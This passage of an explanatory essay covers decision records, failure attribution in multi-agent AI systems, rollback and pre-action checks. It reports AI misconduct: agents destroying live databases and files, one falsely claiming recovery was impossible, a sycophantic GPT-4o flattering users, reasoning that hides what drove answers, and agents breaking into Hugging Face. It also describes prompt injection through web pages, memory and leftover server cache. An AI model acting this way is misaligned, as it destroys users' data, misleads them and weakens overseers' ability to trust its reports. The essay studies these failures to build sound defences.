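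An organisation can test whether two reviewers are independent by giving them the same set of cases with known errors. If each misses 40 of 200 errors and they miss 8 in common, their misses are independent. If they miss 24 in common, the correlation between their misses is 0.5. The set has to include false source data as well as visible mistakes. Otherwise, two reviewers who never check a claimant's income could appear independent.

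## Recording how a decision was made

Two employees who don't check a claimant's income can approve a repayment order for money the claimant doesn't owe and still leave a complete record. The record contains the calculation, the amount, both names and the time of each approval, exactly as the software wrote them.

### Four things a record might establish

People who call a log reliable may mean that the recorded event happened, that nobody has altered the entry since, that the entry is true, or that the log shows what caused the decision. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

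| What the record might establish | In the benefits example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The event happened | The system sent the claimant a repayment order | Software that can't send an order without writing an entry |
| Nobody altered the entry | The entry still has its original wording | Chained hashes, with a copy of the latest one kept elsewhere |
| The entry is true | The claimant earns 1,200 a week | A source outside the system, such as her payslips |
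| The log shows the cause | An import program filled a blank field with "weekly" | The history of the data, or a test with the suspected cause removed |

A hash, like the digest of a software release, is a short code that changes if anybody alters the data behind it. In a chained log, each entry's hash *h* also covers the hash of the entry before it:

***h*ₙ = H(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)**

If somebody changes entry 40 in a log of 100, its hash no longer matches. They could hide the change by recalculating the hashes of entries 40 to 100, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. Auditors therefore need a copy of the latest hash stored where nobody with access to the log can reach it.

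The chain protects a false entry as well as a true one. In the benefits example, a perfect log would list every step from the stored pay period to the repayment order. It would accurately record that the software read the pay period as weekly, even though the claimant is not paid weekly. Each step follows correctly from the previous one, so an auditor who reads only the log will find nothing wrong. If the log also names the source of each value, an investigator at least knows where to look.

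Many logs don't record how a decision was made. Another article published by ISACA argues that saving only prompts and answers does not create an audit trail. For example, an AI assistant might correctly answer an employee's question about executives' pay using data that the employee had no right to see. The saved prompt and answer would look normal. To find the breach, an auditor would need to know who asked, what data the system retrieved, which access rules applied, and which versions of the model and data were in use.

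### The Horizon prosecutions

In the British Post Office scandal, courts convicted people based on records that were often false. The records came from Horizon, an accounting system without AI. Fujitsu supplied it, and from 1999 the Post Office installed it in branches run by mostly self-employed sub-postmasters. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should have. If the till held less, the Post Office usually demanded that the sub-postmaster pay the difference, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself.

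A log can be complete and still be false, as a bug in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, shows. In 2015 a sub-postmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, entered a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't clear, so she kept pressing the key, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. Her accounts now showed £32,000, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. All four entries came from real key presses, and the accounts were wrong without anyone altering them.

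Fujitsu's witnesses assured courts that checksums, which work much like hashes, protected the archived data from alteration. But a checksum can only protect data once it reaches the archive. In his *Horizon Issues* judgment of December 2019, in a civil case brought by about 550 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. He also found that Fujitsu staff had been able to insert or change branch transactions remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Once archived, those transactions would have been protected by checksums like any others.

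The law of evidence made these records hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, which the Law Commission had considered impractical, and courts again presumed that a machine worked unless there was evidence to the contrary. A defendant could rebut the presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence of Horizon's faults.

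Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was in this position at her trial in 2010. Her defence argued that Horizon might have produced the shortfall of about £74,600 and asked for more data about the system. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in *Hamilton and others v Post Office* (2021). It found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall in an unreliable accounting system as a proven loss and had in effect required the accused to prove that no money was missing. The court upheld the convictions of three other appellants because the reliability of Horizon's data had not been essential to their cases. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

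Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He concluded that senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation still maintained that Horizon's data was accurate. He also reported that 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal. The Ministry of Justice had begun collecting evidence in January 2025 on whether to change the presumption about computers.

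The evidence against Horizon also came largely from records. Experts in the civil case identified the bugs using a log of known errors and a large collection of fault reports that Fujitsu's engineers had kept. Those files could have helped earlier defendants if their lawyers had received them. A court that admits a computer's output as evidence therefore needs access to that computer's fault history.

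### Finding the faulty step in a log

Even when a log is accurate, an investigator still has to find the step that went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created a test of this called Who&When. It consists of 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. Three experts marked the decisive error in each log, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, let *τ* be the original run, and let *τ*(*t*) be the run with the mistake at step *t* corrected. The decisive step is then

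***t*\* = the smallest *t* for which *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*(*t*)) = 0**

The experts needed about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15–30% of their annotations. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether language models could identify the responsible agent and the step. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases. The best method for finding the step was right in only 14.2%, compared with about 11.6% for choosing a step at random. For logs of more than 90 steps, accuracy was close to zero.

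Results improved considerably in 2026. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a model map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then trace suspicious items back to their source and forward to their effects. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also looked for loops in which agents repeat the same failed approach, in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) checked whether each agent had correctly used the information it received, since an agent can misread a correct result or accurately pass on a wrong one.

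| Method | Hand-built system (58 logs) | Generated systems (126 logs) | All 184 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 32.8% | 50.0% | about 45% |
| Guo and colleagues | 31.0% | 54.0% | about 47% |
| Deng and colleagues | not reported separately | not reported separately | 52.7% |

Each percentage is the share of logs in which the method found the exact step. The methods ran on different language models, so small differences between their scores mean little. Logs from the hand-built system can run to 130 steps, while logs from the generated systems have at most about ten, which helps explain the gap between the columns.

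Finding an error's approximate location is easier than finding the exact step. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the error in 71.7% of cases, compared with 68.5% when the same language model read the whole log at once. The newer methods therefore help an engineer who can inspect several steps around a suspected error less than one who needs the exact step.

Scores for finding the decisive error in a log are much higher when researchers plant the error. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a log by how likely each was to contain the decisive error. It found 90.9% of planted errors but only 27.1% and 37.5% of the errors in two sets of natural failures. Planted errors may leave traces that real ones don't. Guo and colleagues had to delete one field from their test logs because it revealed the planted step in 636 of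 811 runs. Duan and colleagues' program still found 86.8% of planted errors after they masked the content words, so it can't have depended much on understanding the mistakes.

The program also did badly on planted errors when it had never seen logs from that kind of agent software. It found 49.0% of them, about the same as a rule that always picks the last step (49.4%). It could still help draw up a shortlist, since the faulty step was among its top three candidates in 78% of cases in one of the sets of natural failures.

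The contents of the log also matter. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that nobody could reliably find the fault in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, because the logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it had received. They collected 220 failures with full inputs, outputs and system descriptions. Their best method for reading logs found the faulty step in 17% of cases when it had only the outputs, and in 30% when it had everything. Accuracy rose to 33% when the method could also rerun the system from a suspected step.

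### Which step counts as the cause

People can also disagree about which step was decisive. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, Chen and colleagues assign the failure to the checker, because the task could still have succeeded until then. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 95 failed runs, instead looks for the origin, the earliest error in the system's state that led to the failure. In the benefits example, the origin is the import that wrote "weekly". For Chen and colleagues, the decisive step might be a later comparison with the tax office's figures that should have caught the error. An agency needs to find the origin if it wants to correct its data, and the failed check if it wants to improve its checking.

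Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that someone reading a log can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. Suppose an agent's summary omits a rule and the agent then breaks that rule. The omission may have caused the violation, but the agent might have broken the rule anyway. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose freezing the run at that point, changing only the suspected cause and letting the same agent continue. If restoring the rule makes the agent obey it, and repeated runs confirm the difference, the omission was probably the cause.

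This works only if the frozen copy matches the original run, and matching hashes don't guarantee that. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states in an environment where tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always behaved like one another, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The hashes matched because the saved data was identical, but that data left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the live run.

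### Recording every transfer of state

Shah and Kathrotia propose a more complete kind of log. Most agent logs list the model's prompts and the tools it used, but omit what happens when information moves from one place to another, for instance from a long working text into a summary. Under their proposal, the harness writes a record at each of eight kinds of transfer:

- reading something from outside;
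- assembling the working text;
- compacting it;
- writing a memory;
- merging memories;
- acting;
- rolling back;
- handing work to another agent.

Each record identifies the inputs and outputs, the source of the content, how far the system may trust that content, the approval in force and the checks that ran. The records form a hash chain in a store that the agent can't change. The harness writes them because the model's own account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong.

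Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction and saves part of the page to its memory. Weeks later, in another session, it retrieves that memory and sends out a confidential file. A log of tool use would show only that the agent sent the file. With transfer records, an investigator could trace the action back to the memory and then to the web page.

Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 240 runs. Half were normal, and half contained planted faults of six kinds, such as a user's rule lost in compaction or an old approval reused after a rollback.

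| Type of log | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard activity log | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool use only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, exact comparisons only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Exact comparisons, which need no language model, missed only cases where a summary had reworded a user's rule and lost its meaning. The links between each item and its source were the most valuable part of the records. Without them, the share of faulty steps found fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. The average record took up only 524 bytes, and the typical delay was less than a tenth of a millisecond, although checks that use a language model take longer and screenshots need far more storage.

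Shah and Kathrotia got the 98.3% on faults they planted at the transfers that their records cover, so it is not an estimate of how the method would perform on natural failures. Duan and colleagues' results show how far accuracy can fall when errors arise by themselves. An agent may also act through a channel that the harness doesn't record, and an attacker may flood the log with events.

The proposal also can't establish that an item was true when it entered the system. Shah and Kathrotia leave this open for stored memories unless a test exists, such as running code to see whether it works. In the benefits example, good transfer records would show that an import program had filled a blank field with "weekly". But if the claimant's employer had reported the wrong pay period, the records would show only that the entry came from the employer's report.

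### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company could store this text as an explanation of the decision. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

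Later work examined the reasoning and the final answer separately. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but none of its answers. Two other models did so in 97.8% of their reasoning texts but only 3.0% and 5.3% of their answers. These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), reasoning and answer diverged over the hint in 19.6% to 94.7% of cases, depending on the model. Longer reasoning did not make the two more consistent. A company that stores only final answers may therefore lose the best available evidence of what influenced them.

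Written reasoning may be more or less faithful than the hint tests suggest. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but a harder task may force it to work through the steps in text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. It also cites work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer, so part of the text played no role in reaching it.

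Newer models may rely less on written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. GPT-6 Astra can also complete a considerably wider range of tasks without any written reasoning. Google DeepMind describes its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors but still considers its reasoning readable and informative.

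Written reasoning can still expose misconduct. OpenAI believes that its system for monitoring this reasoning would probably have caught its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face if it had been running at the time. But people outside the developers have few ways to check how reliable the reasoning is. Davies and Bearman selected five indicators, covering access to the reasoning, readability, faithfulness, the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss, and how much reading the reasoning adds to watching actions alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some but not all of the five.

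A model's stated reasoning can be faithful and still rely on a false record, so an agency should store that reasoning as evidence of how the model reached its decision and check the facts in it separately.

### Later cases and appeals

Records are most useful for preventing repeat failures. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, examined 22 failures in a personal assistant built from AI agents, each of which went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. In one, an error page got into stored data, and a language model turned it into a news analysis of a Hugging Face crisis that never happened. People reading the output found about 70% of the failures. In a review of 15 incidents, the system's automatic checks had prevented none. Wu then traced each cause and added checks that could block 87% of the incidents from recurring. The study covers one system, and the system's operator did the assessment.

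A record can also show who entered a value, who approved an action and what information they had. This helps to assign responsibility but isn't enough on its own. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish between tracing a technical failure and allocating legal or organisational responsibility for it. For example, a log may prove that an import program wrote "weekly" in a blank field, but whether the software supplier or the agency must compensate the claimant depends on their contract and the law.

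A record matters most to the person affected if they can use it to contest the decision. The CJEU dealt with this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. CK wanted to know how the agency had reached this result, but it withheld details, partly on the ground that they were trade secrets.

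Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The court held that this means the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people could not use either to challenge a decision. It may be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

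Trade secrets don't automatically override the right to an explanation. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

In the benefits example, the agency could comply by writing, "We calculated your yearly income as 62,400 from pay of 1,200 a week. If your income were below the limit, you would not have to repay anything." The claimant, who earns 1,200 a month, would immediately see the mistake. She could contest the order with her payslips, even though the auditors who checked the log had found nothing wrong. A general statement that the agency considers income, household size and savings would not have helped her find the mistake.

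The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so the agency might argue that it doesn't apply if an official genuinely decided the case. Under the SCHUFA ruling, that argument is weaker if the official relied heavily on an automated result. The claimant also has to ask for the explanation, and the agency may already have collected the money by the time she receives it.

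## Reversing what has been done

An explanation may help the claimant contest the repayment order, but it doesn't return money the agency has already collected. Halting the software prevents further orders, a reviewer can refuse the next one, and a record shows which orders went out. After any of these measures, somebody still has to repair the system's state and deal with the effects it has already had.

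Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state, such as last night's copy of a database. Compensation is a new action, such as a refund, that offsets one nobody can undo. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a proposal for managing workflows written by AI, combines the two because restoring a saved state does not reverse effects outside the system. It also keeps the history complete by adding compensating entries after the original ones instead of replacing them.

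### What a rollback needs

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, describes how programs restart from saved states, called checkpoints, after a failure. The methods it covers assume that a program stops running when it fails. The latest checkpoint is then usually sound, because the program was working correctly until it crashed.

Unlike a crashed program, a program with a flawed state keeps running and may copy the flaw into every later checkpoint. Its operators need a checkpoint from before the flaw, so they have to find out when it began. Some recovery methods also log all incoming messages so that a restarted program can replay them and recreate its state just before the crash. If one of those messages introduced the flaw, replaying it will introduce the flaw again.

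An old enough checkpoint may no longer exist. The failures that Wu studied in a personal assistant went unnoticed for up to 60 days, so a company that deletes its backups after 30 days could find the flaw in every copy it has left. Going back a long way also discards correct work:

**work discarded = time from the last clean checkpoint to the flaw + time from the flaw to the rollback**

Suppose the benefits agency copies its database every midnight. The import program writes "weekly" in the claimant's record at noon on 3 March, and someone discovers the error at noon on 20 April. A rollback would discard 48.5 days of work. At 500 correct changes a day, the agency would lose more than 24,000 of them to remove one wrong word. Hourly copies would reduce the loss by less than half a day, because most of it comes from the late discovery.

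In this case it is better to correct the one entry and recalculate everything that depends on it. The agency then has to know which results came from that entry. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that staff who find a bad record can list the effects they need to compensate for. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism.

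### The domino effect

Programs that exchange messages have to return to states that are consistent with each other. Elnozahy and colleagues call a set of states consistent if every message recorded as received in one program's state is also recorded as sent in the sender's state. A message that has been sent but not yet received causes no inconsistency, because it may still be on its way.

Suppose the agency's benefits program and its payments program both start at 9:00. The benefits program saves its state at 10:00 and 12:00, and the payments program at 11:00 and 13:00. At 14:00 someone discovers that the benefits program's state became flawed shortly after 12:00.

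| Program | Returns to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 12:00 | Its later state is flawed |
| Payments | 11:00 | At 12:30 it received a message that the benefits program, back at 12:00, has not sent |
| Benefits | 10:00 | At 11:30 it received a message that the payments program, back at 11:00, has not sent |
| Payments | 9:00 | At 10:30 it received a message that the benefits program, back at 10:00, has not sent |
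| Benefits | 9:00 | At 9:30 it received a message that the payments program, back at 9:00, has not sent |

Both programs have lost five hours of work because of a flaw less than two hours old. Elnozahy and colleagues credit the computer scientist Brian Randell with describing this domino effect in a 1975 article, reprinted as *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1978). In it, Randell was looking for ways to recover from mistakes in a program's design as well as from broken hardware.

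Programs can avoid the domino effect by coordinating their checkpoints. If both had saved a consistent state at 12:00, both could return to 12:00 without going back any further. But the agency can't make a debt collector or a bank restore its computers to an earlier hour. Elnozahy and colleagues call everything that can't roll back "the outside world". Their examples are a printer, which can't erase a character it has printed, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has paid out.

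### Compensating transactions

Within a single database, undoing an unfinished transaction is relatively simple. The database owns all the data involved, so it can restore every original value. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for longer jobs, which they called sagas. As *AtomicFaaS* (2026) explains, programmers split the job into smaller transactions and pair each one with a compensating transaction. If the job fails after step *k*, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

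***T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ, *C*ₖ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁**

For example, a travel site might book a flight and a hotel and then find no rental car. It would cancel the hotel and then the flight, and the customer might still owe a cancellation fee. Other services can see and act on the effects of each step until its compensation runs. *AtomicFaaS* notes that some effects, such as a sent email, have no compensation.

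*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Developers can simply prompt an agent to recover from a failure, but the agent has to infer what to undo from its working text and the descriptions of its tools, so an error in the working text may lead to a wrong repair.

Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked, and its move commands destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the folder that had never been created. In another case, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database and wrongly stated that a rollback was impossible. The customer tried one anyway and recovered his data. Vanlightly concludes that repair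 may require people or separate tools that don't rely on the agent's mistaken view of the system.

### When the debt has reached a collector

Suppose the claimant's order was for 3,000. The agency passed the debt to a collection office, which added a fee of 200 and has already taken 500 from her wages.

If the agency restores its database to the evening before the faulty import, it removes the word "weekly" but also loses the order. The claimant still has the letter, and the collector still has a claim for the remaining 2,700. The result is inconsistent by Elnozahy and colleagues' definition, because the collector has received a claim that the agency's records do not show as sent. An employee who takes the claimant's call will find no debt to cancel. When the collector forwards the 500, the agency won't know what the money is for.

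Compensation keeps the record of the order and works backwards from the latest effect:

| What happened | Compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The collector took 500 | Refund the money | Interest on a loan she took out to pay her rent |
| The collector added a fee | Cancel the fee | The collector's costs, which the agency may have to pay |
| The agency passed on the debt | Withdraw the claim | Copies the collector has sent to credit agencies |
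| The agency sent the order | Withdraw it in writing | The time and worry it cost her |

The agency should first ask the collector to suspend collection, since the collector may otherwise take another instalment while the refund is under way. If a bank has already refused her a loan because of the listed debt, removing the listing won't reverse the refusal.

Sagas are also designed for jobs that stop partway. Here every step succeeded, and the flaw was in the claimant's record before the first step began. The agency therefore has to correct the pay period and repair the import program as well as run the compensating transactions.

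### Knight Capital

An earlier version of a system can be more dangerous than the current one. Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, discovered this on 1 August 2012, when its staff removed new code that was working correctly. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a few days earlier Knight had updated the software that sent its share orders to the exchanges.

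The software ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to install the new code on one of them. That server still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker in customers' orders that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally stopped trading once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares and did not retest the rest of the function. When marked orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg kept sending new orders to the market without checking how many shares it had already traded.

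While the software was still trading, Knight's staff tried to find the cause. In one attempt, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Customers' orders still carried the marker, which now activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

The old code had been harmless for years only because no orders carried the marker. The staff restored that code without changing the orders, which created a combination Knight had not been running before the update. They also had not yet found the flaw, which was on the server they had missed. Disconnecting the software from the market would have stopped the faulty orders without a diagnosis, but the SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to do that. It also concluded that a simple double check of the installation could have revealed the missed server.

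In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It then held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it would have to buy back. Restoring a backup could not cancel these trades, because each involved another party. Knight could only offset them with further trades, and doing so accounted for part of its loss of more than $460 million, or about 7% of the combined positions.

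Knight's trades also affected other traders. In 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. Some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. Knight's later trades did not undo either effect.

### Memory left over on the server

A rollback of an AI agent's work can miss state that the application does not show. The server running a language model often keeps a processed form of the earlier text, called the key-value cache, so that the model doesn't have to process it again. If an application rejects an agent's attempt and deletes it from the transcript, the cache may still contain the attempt.

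Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested whether a deleted attempt can still affect an agent's decision through the server's cache. The agent had to send a sensitive file to an approved recipient. First, the application started an attempt in which outside text named a different recipient, then rejected and deleted that attempt. The server kept the old cache in one version of the test and rebuilt it from the remaining transcript in the other. The text submitted for the final decision was the same in both.

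With the old cache, the agent sent the file to the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases, across seven openly available models in nine variations each. With a rebuilt cache, this never happened. In 7 of the 25 cases, the deleted text had mentioned the recipient without giving an instruction. When the researchers replaced the recipient's name in the cache with neutral text of the same length, the errors disappeared, so the deleted content had caused them.

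Two of the models made the mistake in every variation, while three never did. The researchers designed the cases to expose the problem, so 25 in 63 is not an estimate of how often it occurs in practice. The problem affects only applications that keep a session's cache after deleting part of the session, not services that reuse stored text only when it exactly matches the new request. Where it occurs, an operator who reads the transcript will see nothing wrong.

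Shah and Kathrotia want a rollback to restore an agent's files, session history, stored memory and server cache together, but to leave the audit log and the record of which approvals the agent has used unchanged. Suppose an agent pays an invoice with a manager's approval, and the operator then restores the state from an hour earlier. If the restored state shows the approval as unused, the agent may pay the invoice again.

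### A course platform deleted during a clean-up

On 26 February 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, a site that offers data courses. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer who ran the agent, describes the events in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, and Fortune also reported them.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up another website with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud services. Terraform lists the services it manages in a state file. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left that file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing services as missing and began to create new ones. He noticed the long list of services being created, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

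While the agent was working, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new computer so that it could compare the two sets of services. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform, and then ran Terraform's command to destroy everything in the file. Grigorev saw the agent announce the command but did not stop it, because removing the duplicates with the program that had created them seemed logical. The damage happened during a repair, when a record of live services was mistakenly used as a list of things to delete.

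The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and rankings. The deletion also removed its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found another copy that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. He rebuilt the servers and network separately. He now pays about 10% more for faster support.

Grigorev has since set up backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, software restores a copy and checks that its data is readable, which tests the rollback before anyone needs it. He also runs all destructive commands himself.

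A second company, PocketOS, also came close to losing its data permanently in April 2026. A coding agent deleted its live database with a single command that required no confirmation. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that the command also removed the backups, because they were stored on the same volume. The cloud provider, Railway, later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In both cases, the backups available to the customer were gone, and recovery depended on the provider.

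### Withdrawing a version of GPT-4o

A trained model can be easier to roll back than a database, because the developer can keep each version as a separate file. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April, and the rollback took about 24 hours, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025).

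The conditions for a rollback were unusually good because OpenAI had an earlier version with more balanced behaviour and knew which update had introduced the problem. It could replace the whole model, which was much easier than finding the flaw in the model's weights would have been.

Restoring the old model did not correct the way OpenAI had trained the new one. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main signal and earlier safeguards against flattery. OpenAI's usual tests and small user trials had not detected the problem, although some experts had raised concerns about the model's style. The company said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would change how it collects and uses feedback. Without such changes, a later update could have had the same flaw.

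The withdrawal also could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. Someone who had quit a job or ended a friendship with its encouragement would have to repair that themselves, if they could.

### Effects that nobody can reverse

Before an agent acts, designers can sort its possible actions by how far people can reverse them. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary computer programs, distinguishes three kinds: reversible actions, such as clearing an unsent draft; actions that can be compensated for, such as sending a mistaken notification, which can be followed by a cancellation message; and irreversible actions, such as deleting an account's archives. Before a rollback, the software would show which effects will remain, to avoid a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility". *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance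 of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds a category for effects that compensation can only partly offset, and requires explicit authorisation for those it can't offset at all.

Some proposals for AI governance would regulate reversible and irreversible harm differently. Authorities could rely on audits, penalties and corrections as long as people can still repair the damage a system does. Once they can't, the rules would have to focus on preventing it. For example, a court can order a retraction when an AI system invents an accusation, but many people who read the accusation will never see the retraction.

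The difficulty is that almost every harm has some irreversible part, if only the time it took to put right. A rule that covered every irreversible effect would apply to each email an agent sends. The size of the remaining damage has to count as well:

**expected lasting damage = chance of a wrong action × damage × share that nobody can repair**

Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's deletions is wrong, and each wrong one destroys data worth 2 million euros. Without a backup, the expected lasting damage is 200 euros per deletion, so a check that costs 20 euros and catches every mistake is worthwhile. With a tested backup that recovers 95% of the value, the expected lasting damage falls to 10 euros, and the same check costs more than it saves. This comparison works for property, but few people would accept it for deaths or wrongful imprisonment, where money can't replace what a person has lost.

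Whether an action can be reversed also depends on the system's design. After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed the command the agent had used so that deleted data stays recoverable for 48 hours. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which holding an agent's external actions in a buffer for validation reduced irreversible mistakes. An email program can similarly hold messages for a few minutes before sending them. Such a delay is less suitable for an emergency call or an urgent dose of medicine, because waiting may itself cause irreversible harm.

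## Checking the state before the system acts

Holding a payment for a few minutes prevents harm only if a person or a program examines it during the wait. Ciappa and others who argue that oversight comes too late want software to run a state check before every action. The check tests whether the facts and permissions behind the action hold, and the software blocks the action if they don't. ISACA's article on intervention describes two other options, which are to carry out a reduced version of the action, for instance with confidential fields masked, or to refer the case to a person.

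An automatic block doesn't depend on anyone responding correctly, and it happens before any damage. The last two figures in the earlier formula for the share of harm prevented are therefore close to 1, so the result depends almost entirely on how many flaws the check detects.

### Preconditions and invariants

A precondition must hold before a particular action. For example, a benefits agency might require a claimant's income record to be less than three months old before its software sends a repayment order. A user's instruction to wait can also serve as a precondition if the harness stores it outside the text that compaction replaces. An invariant must hold at all times, such as "nobody repays more than they received". Software can protect an invariant by calculating the state an action would produce and refusing the action if that state breaks the rule.

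The check also needs to control whatever carries out the action. According to ISACA's article, many companies can already score risks or detect anomalies, but the work continues because nothing in its path can stop it.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four checks on a customer service agent for a simulated airline. The agent's instructions contained the airline's rules, but the booking software carried out any well-formed command, including forbidden cancellations. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong without any error message. The checks read the database before each change and rejected changes that broke a rule. They raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs produced almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test.

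In one task, a customer gave false information to get a cancellation that the rules didn't allow. Agents with the checks handled this correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most 1 in 16 without them. They succeeded because the check relied on the database rather than the customer's story. If the database had been wrong and the customer right, the same check would have refused a valid request.

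### Comparing the claimant's income with tax records

To find a false entry, the software needs a source other than the record itself. Before sending a repayment order, the agency could compare the stored yearly income *S* with the tax office's figure *T* and hold the order if

**|*S* − *T*| > 0.1 × *T***

The claimant's record lists 62,400 and the tax office has 14,400. The difference of 48,000 is far above the permitted 1,440, so the software holds the order. An employee who compares the two figures may notice that the first is exactly 52/12 of the second, which suggests that someone confused weeks with months.

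The same check would miss other problems:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The employer reported the same wrong pay to both offices | The figures agree and the order goes out |
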